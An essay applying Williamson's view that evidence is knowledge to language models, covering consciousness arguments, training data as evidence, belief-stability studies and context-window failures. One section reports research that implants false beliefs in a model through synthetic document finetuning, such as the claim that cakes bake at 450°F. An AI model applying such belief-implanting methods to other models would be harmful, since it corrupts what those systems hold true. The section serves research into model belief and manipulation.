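Many philosophers think that knowledge requires justification, and some doubt that a language model can have justification, because it has no contact with the world. Cappelen and Dever reply to a sceptic who argues that a model has no senses, so it can't gain evidence, and that without evidence it can't be justified and so can't have knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that the training text told the model things, as a teacher tells a class. A network in training does not yet understand English, so the text can't tell it anything. Models also know things that no training text contains and reject things that some training texts assert. Cappelen and Dever propose instead that a model's inclination to say something can itself be evidence for it. They compare this to the way a sentence strikes a speaker as grammatical. Speakers can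 usually tell before they can explain why, largely because of long exposure to the language. A model's inclination to name Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia also comes from exposure, on a huge scale. Perhaps, they suggest, the model is looking to see what the capital is, using a faculty that people lack. They allow that this may be evidence only in an extended sense.

This proposal needs changing under E=K, because an inclination is not a proposition and so can't be evidence. The proposition that the model has the inclination could be evidence, but only if the model knew that it had the inclination. A defender of E=K can instead treat the inclination as Williamson treats experience, as a means of coming to know something. If a model has come to know through training that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, then that truth is part of its evidence and doesn't have to be based on earlier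 evidence.

E=K also weakens the sceptic's argument. If E=K is true, claiming that a model has no evidence amounts to claiming that it knows nothing, which is what the argument was meant to prove. The sceptic therefore needs a separate reason to think that a system without senses can't know things. People learn a great deal about history from texts alone, though they learned to understand language by living among people and objects.

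Declan Smithies offers a reason unrelated to access to the world. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, he argues that justification depends on phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to see red. He begins with blindsight, a condition in which damage to the visual cortex removes conscious vision from part of the visual field. Patients asked to guess whether there is an X or an O in the blind area are often right. They regard their answers as guesswork, and Smithies thinks this is reasonable. On his view, the visual information their brains process does not justify them in believing anything about the letter.

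Since blindsight patients also don't use the information spontaneously, consciousness might not be what matters. Smithies adds the missing abilities one at a time. In super-blindsight, an imaginary case from the philosopher Ned Block, a person forms confident beliefs about the blind area without prompting. In hyper-blindsight the person can also report reliably on the unconscious states that carry the information. Smithies thinks neither ability would justify the person's beliefs, because a reliable tendency to form true beliefs is not enough. He compares these people to a clairvoyant whose hunches are accurate but who has no reason to trust them. He extends the conclusion to philosophical zombies, beings that function exactly as people do but have no conscious experience. In his 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* he concludes that "zombies cannot know anything about the world".

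If Smithies is right and language models are not conscious, they know nothing, however accurate their answers. Storing facts without being conscious of them, as people do, would not be enough for a model to know them. Smithies accepts that I can be justified in believing that Henry VIII had six wives when I am not thinking about it and have forgotten where I learned it. But he also holds that beliefs tend to give rise to conscious judgements, which a model without consciousness can't make.

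Howell, in a review of *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, replies that Smithies underestimates zombies. A zombie's perception works just as ours does, though we tend to imagine a zombie as someone with blindsight. When people see something, it seems to be in front of them, which it doesn't when they merely imagine it. A zombie must have some unconscious state that makes the same difference to how it thinks and acts, and Howell asks why that state can't justify its beliefs. He admits to feeling that without consciousness he would be "flying epistemically blind", but he distrusts the feeling, because it is hard to imagine losing consciousness without also losing what consciousness does. He grants that Smithies may still be right about people.

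Howell's objection gives only limited support to the view that language models can have evidence, because the models are not functional copies of people. If he is right, a model might need some internal difference between what it has taken in as fact and what it merely writes, for instance in a story, to have evidence. Researchers can look for this difference without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

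*Can AI Know?* (2024) reaches a similar result from the definition of knowledge. It argues that the traditional analysis, on which knowledge is justified true belief that avoids Gettier's counterexamples, does not require conscious experience. Anyone who thinks knowledge does require experience therefore has to change the analysis or accept that an AI system might know things. Smithies could answer that the analysis already requires experience, because justification does. The paper's argument therefore works only against people who don't share his view of justification.

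E=K doesn't mention experience, and Smithies's case against rival theories relies partly on a judgement that defenders of E=K reject. He holds that a brain in a vat whose experiences matched mine would be as justified as I am in thinking that a cup is on the desk. If I see the cup, I know that it is there and the brain does not, so under E=K our evidence differs. A defender of E=K can still agree with Smithies about ordinary blindsight, for the simpler reason that patients who think they are guessing don't believe their answers. Super-blindsight, the case that most resembles a language model, is harder, because I find it much less clear that the person knows nothing about the blind area. But Williamson allows that experience may be necessary for gaining some evidence, so E=K does not guarantee that an unconscious system could know anything.

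### Five definitions of knowledge

The dispute depends partly on what "know" means. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions from philosophy, restated them so that they could apply to language models, and suggested ways of testing a model against them. For a model that correctly answers "2019" to the question about the bridge, the definitions call for different checks, roughly as follows:

| What knowledge is | What a researcher could check |
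|---|---|
| True belief, where believing something includes accepting what follows from it | Whether the model gives the same date when asked in other words, and agrees that the bridge had reopened by 2020 |
| Justified true belief | Whether the model can also give good reasons for the date |
| A basic state that can't be broken down into belief and other conditions | Whether the network handles facts it knows differently from guesses |
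| Belief that comes from an intellectual virtue, such as careful reasoning | Whether a dependable process produced the date, or a coincidental pattern in the training text |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | Whether relying on the date gives right answers to other questions |

The idea that knowledge is a basic state comes from Williamson, but the version that Fierro and colleagues use leaves out his requirement that what is known must be true. A model could pass a test for their version with the false date "2021", so passing would not show that the model has evidence in Williamson's sense.

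They also surveyed about a hundred professional philosophers and computer scientists, asking which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can really know things. Answers to the second question are hard to interpret without answers to the first. Two people can both say that models know things, one meaning that a model has true beliefs and the other that its output is useful for prediction, without either thinking that the model has what Williamson calls knowledge. The survey dates from 2024, when GPT-4 was the natural example of a capable model.

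### Knowledge of a more limited kind

Some philosophers credit models with a limited form of knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a structure inside it corresponds to the rule and helps cause its behaviour, but nobody can simply read the rule off its workings. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system with a database has explicit knowledge if it answers "Paris" by looking up the statement that Paris is the capital of France. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside it. For example, a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may fit both a rule about ear shape and a rule about pupil shape.

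Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that current language models can, and cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a model's internal association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The altered model also said that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This effect on a related answer suggests that the researchers had found something that works like a stored claim, not only a stored phrase. Budding regards the evidence as convincing but preliminary.

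The same experiment shows why tacit knowledge is not enough for E=K. After the change, the structure that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin functioned in the same way as the one that had placed it in Paris, but nobody knows that the tower is in Berlin, because it isn't there. Requiring tacit knowledge to be true would exclude this case, but Williamson distrusts this kind of condition because theorists add it by hand. Smithies goes further and cites tacit knowledge of grammar as a mental representation that can't justify beliefs. Budding acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word, since knowing the capital of France seems to require the concepts of France and of a capital.

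Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model can settle what it thinks. They imagine a speaker who produces sentences by rough shortcuts, which have adjusted over time to the rules of grammar. The speaker follows the rules, but a scientist who examined the speaker's brain in mid-sentence would find only the shortcuts. A researcher might also read too much into what is inside a system. If a component responds most strongly to images that look to people like a dog's snout, the researcher might conclude that the system recognises snouts, but that description is the researcher's own. The Eiffel Tower experiment should therefore be interpreted cautiously. But if two models both answer "2019", and one has retained the date while the other has guessed it, examining their workings may help to tell them apart.

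In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) describes models as reliable transmitters of claims that people have already justified. Hila borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also includes an understanding of why those processes deserve trust. On Hila's view, language models have something like animal knowledge but no access to the reasons their claims are well founded. They also depend on data that people select, and can't check it against the world. Models that search the web or run programs can now do some checking, although they may still rely on a bad result.

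A model's lack of reflective knowledge matters little for E=K, since Williamson does not require it of young children or other animals. The question is whether a transmitter has even animal knowledge. Hila is stricter than Sosa and holds that only justification through accessible reasons produces knowledge. But Hila also observes that students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and teachers that they simply trust. If a student can know a historical date in this way, then passing on what others have established doesn't prevent a model from knowing it. Unlike a textbook, the student can use the date to answer new questions. A model can often do this too, which is the best reason for comparing it to the student.

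### If models know nothing

If the sceptics are right that language models know nothing, then under E=K the models have no evidence, and a researcher who complains that a model ignored its evidence is mistaken. If the models nevertheless have credences, a strange result follows. A thinker with no evidence should be only as confident in a claim as the claim was plausible before any evidence came in, so a model that was 99% confident that Paris is the capital of France would be far too confident.

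If a language model had no evidence, researchers could still assess its answers, just as people judge a thermometer by its readings without supposing that it has evidence about the weather. Researchers could measure the share of a model's answers that are right and compare it with the model's stated confidence. They could also check that its probabilities for different reopening dates don't add up to more than 1, and that it gives the same date when someone rewords the question.

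Researchers could also judge a model's answers by a person's evidence. Someone who had read the web page, and who knew how often such pages are wrong, would have evidence about when the bridge reopened, and researchers could check whether the model's reply matches what that person should conclude. Experiments that compare models with an ideal observer could continue on this basis, with the observer representing a well-informed reader. They could no longer show that a model had responded badly to evidence of its own.

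The arguments from belief and consciousness both rely on claims that a defender of E=K has some reason to reject, though neither argument is plainly wrong. The working assumption from here on is that language models know some things.

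## Training data and the facts a model retains

If a language model knows anything, it owes most of that knowledge to training, so it is natural to treat the training text as its evidence, much as the documents in an archive are a historian's evidence. On this view, a passage saying that a bridge reopened in 2019 is part of the model's evidence even if it left no usable trace in the weights. On E=K, the model's evidence includes only the truths it still knows when someone asks the question. On a third view, training supplies no evidence and only sets how plausible the model finds things before it receives any.

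### Training as induction from text

The case for counting the training text as evidence starts with Pietsch's argument, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, that training is a form of induction, or inference from particular cases to general patterns. The cases are the sequences of tokens in the training text. Developers decide how many layers the network has, but they assume almost nothing about language itself, so whatever the model captures about language must have come from the text. Pietsch adds that this kind of induction needs varied evidence, which explains why developers want text from as many contexts as possible.

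This is a good description of how a model learns language, but the particular cases are facts about text, such as the fact that "2019" followed "The bridge reopened in" in a certain document. That is a fallback proposition, and a pattern inferred from many such propositions is a pattern in what people write. Drawing a conclusion about the bridge itself requires the further assumption that people who write about bridges usually get the dates right.

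Suppose that ten training documents date a bridge's reopening, six to 2019 and four to 2021. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives 2019 a probability of *q* and 2021 a probability of 1 − *q*, its average penalty is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards 60%, the share of documents that give 2019. Someone who treated the documents as evidence would calculate the probability differently. Suppose that each document is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that the two dates were equally plausible at the start. Four documents on each side cancel out, which leaves two in favour of 2019, so its probability is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. This figure depends on how reliable the documents are and how they are related,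 such as whether they copied one another, neither of which the penalty measures.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, also say that when a corpus contains several answers to one question, pretraining raises the probability of all of them, usually without recording where or when each was written. For example, web pages collected in 2020 name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, and pages from 2022 name Rishi Sunak. A model trained on both may give either name more or less at random, or give the one that is more common in the corpus.

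Posttraining probably corrects some of this. Raters tend to prefer true answers, so tuning towards their preferences may lead the model to favour the kinds of text that are usually right. The result would resemble a vote among the relevant texts in which better sources count for more. It can be more accurate than most of the individual texts, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it fails where most writers make the same mistake.

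When a model answers at once, without writing out any reasoning, its answer probably derives from the answers people gave in texts like those it was trained on. Even a well-run vote among those answers is not quite the same as weighing the evidence. Similarly, many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem without having studied the proof. If asked for its reasons afterward, the model may give good ones, but they did not lead it to the answer. Reasoning that the model writes out before it answers is more likely to affect the result, but the model still reasons from claims it has retained or can find in its context, without consulting the corpus.

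In principle, a network could weigh some of the evidence during training. If one document describes the opening ceremony and another says which year the mayor attended it, the network might combine the two as it adjusts to both. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *EpiK-Eval*, tested this kind of combination on models that were tiny by current standards. They wrote 1,800 short stories, such as a list of what Tom did on each day of his holiday. They trained one copy of each model on the whole stories, and another on the same stories cut into 6,800 pieces, each a separate document with a part number in its title. Then they asked questions such as how many times Tom went fishing, and required the model to recite the story before answering. The copies trained on the pieces did much worse because they had trouble recalling the stories. When they recited a story correctly, they reasoned about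 it as well as the others. Larger models may do better, but the result counts against the idea that a model can draw on everything its corpus supports.

Under E=K, there is a more basic objection to counting training text as a model's evidence. The text is gone after training, and what a thinker has completely forgotten is no longer part of their evidence. The model may never have had that evidence, since, as Cappelen and Dever observed, a network early in training does not understand English.

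Treating the corpus as the model's evidence also leads to unfair judgments. The model would go against its evidence whenever it contradicted a sentence that appeared once among the trillions of words in its training data. A researcher can reasonably complain that a training procedure extracts too little from good text, but that is a criticism of the procedure and the people who chose it. It doesn't show that the model answered badly given what it had retained.

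### Forgetting where one learned something

If the text is gone, a model that still answers "2019" has the date but nothing to support it. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in people as a difficulty for evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified at a given time if and only if the evidence one has at that time supports it. Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1986 that people rarely keep track of their original reasons, and that doing so would clutter their minds. In 1999 Alvin Goldman gave the example of Sally, who read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her health. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Most people would say that her belief is still justified. If she had read it in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten that too, her belief would seem unjustified, although the evidence she can now call to mind is the same in both cases.

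The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* presents the problem with a similar pair of cases. In one, a person has forgotten their good evidence for a belief. In the other, a person formed a belief for bad reasons, then forgot both those reasons and all the evidence against it. An evidentialist can reject the common verdict on one of the cases, but then has to explain why that verdict seems so natural.

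E=K handles the two versions of Sally fairly easily. If she learned from a good source that broccoli is good for her and has remembered it, she knows it, so it is part of her evidence and she doesn't need the article as well. If she got it from the tabloid, she never knew it, so it isn't part of her evidence even if it is true. The drawback is that Sally can't tell which case is hers. Defenders of E=K have already accepted this kind of consequence, since two people who see the same white smoke over the Vatican may also differ in what they know.

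The same reasoning covers a model that retains "2019" but has lost every source for it. If it knows the date, the date is part of its evidence. The comparison with Sally is imperfect, because she once read and understood the article. The model's knowledge would be more like most people's knowledge that kangaroos live in Australia. They picked it up from many books, programmes and conversations, and few could say when they learned it. Hardly anyone would deny that they know it, so the lack of a remembered source does not show that a model lacks knowledge.

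A person who remembers getting a date from a particular website can stop relying on it if they learn that the website is unreliable. A person who has forgotten the source can't do this, and neither can a language model. If someone asks a model how it knows when a bridge reopened, it may name a plausible newspaper, but training did not leave it a record of which documents moved its weights towards the answer "2019".

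### Training as a starting point

The third reading compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped newborns' brains, but we don't usually count their distant ancestors' environment as the newborns' evidence. That environment influenced how they tend to respond before they learn anything. Perhaps training does the same for a model. Its weights would then determine its initial probabilities, and its evidence would begin with the prompt. This fits how models work fairly well, because the weights stay fixed during a conversation while the context changes.

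The comparison is persuasive for general inclinations, such as how readily a model believes an anonymous forum post, but less so for particular facts. An initial probability is supposed to reflect how plausible something is before any evidence comes in, and someone who knows nothing about France has no reason to think Paris a more plausible capital than Lyon. If a model gives Paris 99%, the figure reflects a huge amount of text that people wrote because Paris is the capital.

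The third reading also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a bad corpus. Suppose someone replaces every mention of the bridge's true reopening date with "2021" before training. If training merely provides a starting point, the resulting model has no less evidence than one trained on the original text, because neither has any. A defender of this reading can reply that some starting points are better than others, but would then have to explain why. The obvious explanation is that the better ones reflect how things are, which is usually the role of evidence.

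A mixed view seems most plausible. Training leaves a model with habits of inference and a general sense of what is likely, which work like initial probabilities. It also leaves the model with some particular truths, and those that it knows are evidence. Experiments could lend support to one reading or another:

| Reading | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The training text is the evidence | The model's answers combine clues from separate documents and give less weight to the kinds of document that are often wrong |
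| Retained truths are the evidence | The model treats some claims as settled. It gives them however the question is worded and uses them as premises in unrelated tasks, and its guesses behave differently |
| Training sets initial probabilities | The model treats nothing as settled. Each claim has a probability, the probabilities fit together, and new text changes them as conditionalization requires |

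The experiment with the divided stories counts against the first row. Such results can't settle the question alone, because it is partly about what is fair to expect of a model. The second row is also incomplete, since a model might treat a falsehood as settled too. Even someone who accepts that retained truths are evidence therefore needs a way to decide which retained contents the model knows.

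Three checks help in judging whether a model knows something. The content must be true, the model should hold it stably when the wording changes and under some challenge, and it should not be an accident that the model got it right. Truth is a strict requirement, but stability and a sound origin are better thought of as signs of knowledge, since Williamson does not define knowledge by a list of conditions.

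### Facts a model can recall only sometimes

Ye and colleagues discuss a weakness that Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse". A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Suppose the training text says that the town bridge was designed by a certain engineer. The model may name the engineer when asked who designed the bridge, but fail to name the bridge when asked what the engineer designed. The likely cause is that training on the sentence makes the engineer's name more probable after the bridge's name, but not the reverse. Models can answer both questions when the sentence is in the context window, so they seem able to draw the inference once they have the fact.

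A model that reliably names the bridge's engineer when asked in one direction, but not the other, probably knows who designed the bridge. Both questions concern the same proposition, and people have similar gaps. Someone learning French may understand *pont* on the page but be unable to produce it when asked for the French word for "bridge", and it would be harsh to say that this person doesn't know what *pont* means. If the model knows the fact, then under E=K the fact is part of its evidence. When asked in the other direction, the model may go against its own evidence because it can't retrieve what it knows.

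A more extreme version of this problem appears in research on facts that a model seems to hold but doesn't output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models, with seven to nine billion weights each, about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, artists' record labels and the companies that made products. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model mark them as right or wrong. They defined how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score.

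The score can come from the probabilities in the model's output alone, or from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the network as its input. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on a separate set of questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. It ranked answers better than any of the output scores for every model and every type of question, with an average relative advantage of 40%. The advantage was 57% for Google's Gemma model and 14% for Meta's Llama model.

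One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the pairs, and the probe ranked it higher in all eight. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

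Whether this counts as knowledge directly affects what the model's evidence includes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in a person. A man heard from a reliable source fifteen years ago that a certain newscaster is usually wrong. The information is still in his memory, but he can't recall it, and he now concludes that the newscaster is probably reliable because most newscasters are. On some accounts, everything stored in his memory is part of his evidence, so his belief goes against his evidence. Other accounts count only what he is thinking of, or what he could easily recall. Under E=K, a thinker can know something without thinking of it, so evidence can be hard to reach.

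However, the probe's success does not show that the model knows the answers. The probe only compares supplied candidates, so it detects something like recognising a name on a list. It can also rank an answer first while scoring it as slightly more likely to be wrong than right, as it did in the bus example, where "Volvo Buses" scored 0.465. When the researchers supplied each answer and measured the probability the model assigned to its being true, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980. A person who was equally ready to accept either company would not know which one made the bus.

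It is reasonable to count a fact as known only if ordinary use of the model can bring it out, such as a question asked from another angle or a direct question about whether the fact is true. Some of the answers a model doesn't state might meet this standard. Gekhman and colleagues tested only fairly small models and did not check whether a model that ranked an answer first also got related facts right.

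### How firmly a model holds a claim

A model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes seems to be guessing. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of answers from 21 open models. They asked whether true statements were true, such as that the city of Surat is in India, then asked again after placing 100 other statements before the question. Some of these were about invented things unlikely to appear in any training text, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Others came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

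Given a page of statements containing invented names or terms, a typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had just accepted. For statements about cities, the median share across models was 0.51 and 0.53 with two sets of invented names, 0.27 with statements from fiction, and 0.17 with only the fictional statements that are true in the story. For definitions of words, it was 0.49 and 0.67 with invented terms, and 0.34 and 0.29 with fictional ones.

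The models may still have known those truths. A model could answer that a statement was true, false, or neither, and the researchers counted both "false" and "neither" as withdrawing it. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model might take the exercise to be about an imaginary world, in which "neither" is a sensible answer about Surat. However, the withdrawn statements were not a random selection. They often involved obscure words, technical terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. One would expect a model to have retained such claims poorly.

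A more recent measure is based on how a claim fits with the other things a model accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) starts from an example in which a model assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. "Oslo is in Norway" is then the more fragile of the two equally probable claims.

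To measure this, they take a claim the model accepts and estimate its probability given each other claim in the same subject area that the model does not reject. The original claim's stability is the share of these cases in which its probability stays above a threshold. If the model does not reject 200 other claims, and the original stays above the threshold for 150 of them, its stability is 0.75. The estimates come from probes that take as input the network's internal response to sentences of the form "Given this, that".

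They applied the measure to 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. The typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for claims about which drugs treat which conditions. The probability of a claim accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. They then paired claims that a model found equally probable but that differed in stability, and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable claims. The differences were mostly small, around one to three percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero.

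Two claims with the same probability responded differently to the same treatment, but this is compatible with the idea that training merely sets initial probabilities. In an ordinary system of probabilities, learning one thing can affect two equally probable claims quite differently. A better test of the idea is whether the probabilities are coherent. Almost none of the pairs that Dies and colleagues measured obeyed the rules of their version of probability theory exactly, but most came close, with a typical error of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject. Initial probabilities should be exactly coherent, so a defender of the idea has to say that the models have them only approximately, or that the probes measure them imprecisely.

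For E=K, the main limitation of any stability measure is that it doesn't measure truth. Dies and colleagues note that a wrong judgement would be highly stable if it withstood all contrary evidence. Stability can help to separate what a model holds from what it guesses, but it can't separate the model's knowledge from its stable errors.

### Where a retained fact came from

Truth and stability are not enough for knowledge. Suppose the only page about the bridge in the training text is from a website that makes up dates for local landmarks, and the date it made up for this bridge, 2019, happens to be correct. The model retains the date and gives the same answer however anyone words the question. But it is right by luck, as Sally would be if the tabloid's claim about broccoli happened to be true, so it doesn't know when the bridge reopened. Under E=K, the date is therefore not part of its evidence.

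No number of questions about the bridge would reveal this. A researcher could ask about other landmarks on the same website, and if the model gave the invented dates for those too, its success with the bridge would look like an accident. The researcher could also search the training text, which can be evidence for the researcher about what the model knows even though it is not the model's own evidence.

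A rough guide is to ask what the model would have retained if the facts had been different. If the capital of France were Lyon, Lyon would appear as the capital in millions of documents, and a model trained on them would answer "Lyon". If the bridge had reopened in 2018, the website would still have made up the date 2019. The guide is easy to apply to famous facts, which many people record independently and correct, but hard to apply to most obscure ones, for which a corpus may contain three or four pages of mixed quality. It is unclear how good the pages must be, and whether to judge the pages on this bridge, pages on local history, or web pages in general. Theories of human knowledge face the same difficulty in specifying how reliable a source must be.

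### False facts that researchers implant

The hardest cases for tests of stability come from researchers who deliberately train models to believe things. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. They chose claims of varying plausibility:

- Invented news from after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
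- False but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Technical errors that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

The researchers compared three methods. One put the claim into the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions that another model had written. Another altered the parts of the network associated with the relevant facts. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, a model wrote a large collection of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. The researchers trained the Llama model on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

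The researchers then tested how deeply the models had absorbed each claim. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the models to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The tasks themselves did not mention the claim. Models trained on the documents regularly used the false temperature in their answers. Models given the claim in the prompt did too, but they often abandoned it under pressure.

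Models trained on the documents mostly kept agreeing with the claims when challenged. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles lowered their agreement only slightly. When another model argued against the claims over four turns of conversation, the trained models often argued back, citing details from the documents. Letting a different model, from the Qwen family, reason longer before it answered also made almost no difference. The main exceptions were the blatant falsehoods. For example, a model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

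Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs inside the network. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of the invented news from after the training data ended and three of the five false claims about earlier events. As far as the probes could detect, the network treated the falsehoods they missed as it treated truths. The researchers add that when a probe could tell an implanted claim from a true one, the model did not necessarily disbelieve the claim, because the probe may have picked up on some quirk of the artificial documents.

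Later work suggests that it matters whether a model gets a claim from training or from the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the effect of training from a prompt. The researchers trained a model on documents, each paired with a block at the start of the prompt that stated the fact the document assumed, to teach the model to treat whatever appeared in the block as true. This worked better than telling the claim to a model without this training. But the model stopped agreeing with the claim after several turns of push-back, and its agreement was weaker than that of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

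If E=K, these experiments show that an implanted falsehood can influence a model's answers as strongly as a true fact without being part of its evidence. The model trained on the cake documents answers consistently, uses the temperature in new tasks and defends it in argument. It passes every check that examines only the model, but it does not know that cakes bake at 450°F, because that is false. A researcher who tried to identify knowledge by a distinctive state inside the network could also be misled, because some of the implants were indistinguishable from true facts there.

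The 20 true facts that the researchers implanted are less clear-cut. The model held them because someone had written documents that assumed them, and the same method had given it just as many falsehoods. If a stranger tells someone 20 truths and 20 lies, and she believes all 40, she probably doesn't know the 20 truths. Likewise, the model probably did not know the implanted truths, unless it had also learned them from its original training. Philosophers could reasonably disagree, since the researchers chose those facts because they were true.

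Counting the implants as non-evidence changes how we judge the model's use of them. In one example, the Qwen model considered both temperatures in its reasoning, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, and still settled on 450°F. If evidence is whatever a thinker is convinced of, the model followed its evidence. Under E=K, it went against its evidence, because the implanted claim was not evidence. The model had very likely retained from ordinary training the fact that recipes commonly recommend 350°F, so that fact was part of its evidence and supported the right answer.

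## The context window: what a model knows about the text in front of it

A model can't consult its training documents when it answers a question, but a web page in its context window is still there, word for word. Even so, it is too quick to count everything in the window as evidence the model has, because we first need to answer Williamson's question about which propositions we mean. There are three to consider here: the false proposition that the bridge reopened in 2021, the fallback proposition that the page gives that date, and the proposition that the window contains a string of tokens in which "2021" comes after "the bridge reopened in".

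Whether a reader may infer what happened from what a page says depends on how trustworthy the page is. But even a trustworthy page is no use to a reader who hasn't taken in what it says, because under E=K the reader's evidence includes only what the reader knows.

### From a string of tokens to what a text says

Someone who knows no English could copy out the string without a mistake and not know what it means. Even for a fluent reader, the string can differ from the message it conveys. If the page reads "The bridge closed in 2017 and opened again four years later", it dates the reopening to 2021, although "2021" appears nowhere on it. If the page discusses two bridges, "2021" may appear on it but refer to the other one.

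The NoLiMa test, short for "no literal matching", measures how well models infer what a text implies. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" appears in a long stretch of irrelevant text, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model must remember from training that the opera house is in Dresden and connect that fact with the sentence. Two models given the same text may therefore learn different things from it, because they remember different facts from training.

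A reader can also fail to know the fallback proposition because she never considers it. Thomas Kelly raised this as a problem for E=K in 2016. In one such case, a demon gives someone an experience exactly like seeing blood on a knife when there is no blood. Suspecting nothing, she believes that there is blood on the knife and never considers the safer claim that there appears to be. If knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know the safer claim either, and E=K leaves her with no evidence for what she believes. Williamson accepts this result. He thinks the good thing about her belief was how she formed it, using dispositions that normally produce knowledge but happened to fail here.

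A model might treat the web page in the same way, taking "2021" as a fact about the bridge without registering it as a claim made on the page. It would then have no evidence from the page. One reason to credit it with the fallback proposition anyway is that the page stays in the window, so the model can usually identify where the date came from if asked. But being able to find something out is different from knowing it. A person with a book open on her desk can look up what the third paragraph says, but may not know until she looks. How closely a model with the page in its window resembles her is partly an empirical question.

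### What models miss

Small models often miss information in their context window. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly when the text was 4,000 tokens long and 17.2% when it was 32,000. Over the same lengths, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

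A sentence's position in the window also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of outputs, and two general language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On one set of long documents, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000. In another test, all three models did worst when the sentence that supported the answer was near the middle of the text. A sentence is no harder to understand in the middle than at the start, so the models were probably failing to take in sentences they could understand.

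Some recent models seem to cope better with length itself. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world graphs, which are networks of linked items, in inputs of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60%, a decline that could be due to chance. These scores don't show whether GPT-5.6-Luna's wrong answers come from failing to find the relevant links in the text or from reasoning badly about links it has found. According to E=K, the links are part of its evidence only in the second case.

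Models can miss things in very short texts too. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, asked models for items in a list by their position. Given four letters, Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last one wrong 27% of the time. Given two lines of code, it usually got the second-to-last line wrong, even though that is just the first line. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights had similar trouble even though it always counted the items correctly. In lists of 20, it found items by their position from the start 83.9% of the time, but by their position from the end only 16.1% of the time.

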